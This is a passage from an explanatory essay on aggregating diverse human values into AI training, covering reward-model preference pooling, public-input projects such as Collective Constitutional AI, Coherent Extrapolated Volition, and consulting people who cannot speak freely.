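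Raters who understood the rule could also gain by lying. If 36 of the 55 who favour deference falsely called deciding for yourself the worst advice, that option's total would fall to 109, and deference would win with 110. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this kind of training is vulnerable because raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to someone. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a chatbot to help American students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which saves most users a little time but may leave a few not knowing how they could afford to go.

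Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can reliably work out people's average benefit from comparisons alone. They propose training the reward model to give each answer a range of scores instead of a single one, so developers can see where raters disagree. When they pooled ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness, this method detected that the raters had used different standards. It could show a developer that people disagree about the graduate, but the developer would still have to decide what to do about it.

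### Asking the public

Several teams have consulted members of the public as well as ordinary raters. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project that they believe produced the first language model fine-tuned on principles from the public. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a survey about the company's Model Spec. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents the Community Alignment dataset, which researchers at Meta built. In the newest experiment, described in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), AI agents represented people in discussions of AI policy.

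| Project | Participants | Where they lived | What they did | Effect on a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 | United States | proposed principles and voted on them | trained an experimental model |
| OpenAI's survey | about 1,000 | 19 countries, about a third in the United States | ranked four answers to each prompt | led to some changes in the Model Spec |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India | chose the best of four answers | supplied public training data |
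| AI representatives | 746 | United States | briefed an agent, and also joined a discussion themselves | none |

Three of these projects included nobody in China. OpenAI's notes on its participants mention China, apparently as a country that some came from, but do not name it as a country of residence. Participants also had to read English, which would have excluded most people in Sichuan. People who have emigrated can't simply stand in for those who stayed, since their views about family and independence may be part of why they left.

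#### Principles and conflicts between them

For Collective Constitutional AI, participants used Polis, an online tool on which people vote on one another's statements. They submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything offensive or irrelevant. Software then sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion, and the researchers scored each statement:

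group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose 95% of group A and 40% of group B agree with a statement, and group A is twice as large. About 77% of all voters agree, but the statement's score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, well below the 0.723 needed for inclusion. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula does protect a large group that disagrees, but not people who are a small minority in both groups.

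The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same. The two sets shared about half of their ideas, but the public put more emphasis on impartiality and on people with disabilities. The public's model showed less social bias than Anthropic's on all nine dimensions tested and was about as good at mathematics and language. In March 2024 Anthropic announced that it had taken a principle about disability rights from this research and added it to the constitution of its commercial models.

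But the public's model matched the political opinions of Americans, both liberal and conservative, slightly less well than the other model did. It seems to have declined to give an opinion more often, as participants who wanted impartiality might have hoped. The principles people want an assistant to follow can therefore differ from their own opinions, and a developer who copied those opinions might not give them the assistant they asked for.

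This method works best on statements that almost everyone accepts. The graduate's father might agree that an assistant should respect an adult's choices, and she might agree that it should respect parents. Both statements could be included in the constitution, with no rule for when they conflict. Huang, Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they left such conflicts to the model and that choosing between principles needs much more human input.

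Anthis and colleagues ran into the same problem with simulated people. They had AI agents write policies for controlling swarms of other agents, and in all 1,000 discussions the agents agreed at the earliest point allowed. To get disagreement, the researchers had to make the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, so that more for one meant less for the others. A public vote on the graduate's question would also have to make people say how much of one value they would give up for another.

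#### Who chooses the options?

OpenAI's participants ranked answers to prompts that the company had selected. They agreed with the Model Spec about 80% of the time, and disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content and criticism of conspiracy theories. But OpenAI used an AI model to determine which answers best fit the Spec, and warns that the model's training probably influenced its interpretation, so the 80% is only a rough measure of public approval.

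Zhang and colleagues show how much it matters which answers people can choose from. Suppose two people tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One wants an answer that speaks of their faith, and the other wants a secular one. If the chatbot offers four answers and all are secular, the religious person can only choose the least bad, and the developer doesn't learn that they wanted a religious one.

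This problem is common. A separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries found that preferences varied widely within every country. But nearly all of the 21 leading models tested, answering in English, leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. This rose to 60% when the researchers told the model to write four answers representing diverse values.

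The change also made training more effective. Retraining a model on the usual kind of answers barely moved it towards any of the four sets of values on Inglehart and Welzel's map. When retrained on the more varied answers, the model expressed the intended values better than the original did, usually in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. A developer who wants to know what Chinese parents think would therefore need to offer them answers they might like, as well as survey more of them.

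#### What happens to people's answers

OpenAI adopted some of the changes that emerged from its survey, postponed others and rejected the rest. In its internal review, the company considered risks that participants hadn't weighed, such as large-scale political persuasion. This is a sensible reason for caution, but the survey was still a consultation, because the company kept the final decision and did not ask participants to approve the final wording.

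Summaries of people's views can also leave out their disagreements. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected about 15,000 criteria for good answers from the same OpenAI participants. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny, in which a man has several wives, in rural Senegal. Under some criteria, a good answer included Islamic context, while under another it left out religious commentary unless the user wanted it. The researchers' short version of the criteria included neither view.

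Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that their short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. To check their scores, they also averaged each answer's position in people's rankings, which gives the same order as a Borda count. The full version keeps the conflicting criteria, so other researchers can try a different rule.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that democratic control depends on who takes part, at which stages, and how much their input changes the outcome, so combining feedback is not enough. By this standard, a thousand people who could stop an AI system's release would have more control than a million who ranked chatbot answers.

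#### AI representatives

Most people don't have time to discuss every decision about AI, so Anthis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do it for them. Each person took part in a discussion with four AI agents, sent an agent to a discussion in their place, and gave their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy. On a scale from 1 to 10, average satisfaction was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single system.

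Agents did not represent everyone equally well. In nearly 6,000 discussions between agents representing simulated people, those told to write longer messages or be less cooperative had more influence on the result. Agents that spoke later or were based on Claude Opus 5 also did better. Someone who had learned not to argue with elders might send a polite agent to defend that value, and lose influence because the agent was polite.

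*Habermolt* (2026), which describes a public platform for such agents, accepts that representation has a drawback even when it works well, because decisions are made for people rather than by them. Voters can replace a bad politician at the next election, but a person whose agent argues badly in thousands of discussions may never read them, and so may not notice the problem.

### What would people want if they knew more?

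All these methods start from what people want now, which may rest on mistakes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed instead that a future AI system far more capable than people should begin by working out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together.

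In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. But it is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. The graduate might similarly want the studio job because she expects to draw all day. If the studio plans to have her answer emails instead, her volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, may be to turn the job down.

Coherence means strong agreement among people's extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky suggested that the strong, clear wishes of 10% of humanity might outweigh the weak, confused wishes of 60%. That would take account of how much people care, which comparisons of answers leave out. He also wanted the system to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

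*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Tarleton, 2010) presents the proposal as an alternative to programming any single moral theory into a machine. The proposal could also appeal to rivals. A developer in San Francisco and one in Beijing might each want to build in their own values, but each would probably rather the other consulted all of humanity than built in theirs. Yudkowsky used a similar argument to defend the idea as fair.

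The most important objection is that people's values might not converge, however much they learned. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists this as one of the main problems, along with the great difficulty of building such a system. People could learn whether the studio is likely to fail and still disagree about whether a father's request is itself a reason to obey.

Extrapolation could even push people further apart. A man who admires obedience may wish he were more obedient, while his daughter wishes she were more independent. If each became more like the person they wanted to be, they would disagree more. The result might also depend on which arguments people heard first, or on whether they developed together in a society more like Sweden or more like China.

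Yudkowsky anticipated part of this objection. He wanted the system to leave options open where people's wishes diverged, and to fail "visibly and safely" if those wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate. This is good advice for a machine that might otherwise remake the world, but it's less useful for an assistant that has to answer the graduate tonight, because even a list of options has to present her parents' wishes in some way.

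He also accepted that different starting procedures might lead to different results, and wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". Within days he revised the idea. He decided that he had confused a procedure for finding out what people want with a description of a good world, and that his rules about how much agreement the system needed belonged in the description.

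Nobody can carry out the proposal now. A developer could ask today's models to predict what people would want after reflection, but those models' answers already lean towards secular and self-expressive values, so they might predict that everyone would come to share those values. Even if the prediction were correct, people would not have consented to it. Yudkowsky himself wrote that people shouldn't believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred is protesting, though he thought a far more capable machine might need different rules.

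### Participants who cannot speak freely

Suppose a developer does recruit 1,000 people in China and asks them to vote on the statement "An assistant should not help people criticise the government." In private, 55% agree and 45% disagree, but two-thirds of those who disagree vote yes out of fear. The developer sees 85% support. Group-aware consensus wouldn't correct this, because the software groups people by how they vote, and most of the dissenters have voted like everyone else. The statement would probably go into the constitution.

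List experiments could show roughly how many people disagree, but they don't let dissenters explain why, or let others hear the explanation and change their minds. So a discussion that leaves out the people who risk the most by speaking misses some of the arguments it was meant to consider. If the state also decides which statements are suitable for the public to see, some of those arguments won't be put to a vote.

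Fear affects some subjects more than others. People in China can probably speak more freely about whether a daughter should take her parents' advice than about whether citizens should obey the Party. But work is not an entirely safe subject, since bloggers have been punished for recommending an easier life. In any country, families can also silence people. A daughter who fills in the survey on her father's phone may not say that she wants to disobey him. A private ballot would help her more than it would help someone who fears the police.

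Where people can answer freely, a procedure like Collective Constitutional AI gives a developer better evidence of what they want and makes the developer's choices easier to criticise. It adds some legitimacy if the developer commits in advance to following the result, and more if people can later change the result. A sample of a thousand people can't consent for everyone else, although random selection gives everyone an equal chance of taking part.

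Where people can't safely refuse, the same procedure adds almost no legitimacy to rules about the government, and it could do harm by making an official demand look like a public choice. But leaving China out would let other people choose the defaults for more than a billion people, many of whom may use the resulting models. A developer could still ask parents and graduates in Sichuan how an assistant should talk about family duty, if it asked privately and offered a real range of answers. It could use their answers, but it couldn't claim that they had also approved the assistant's silence about the Party.
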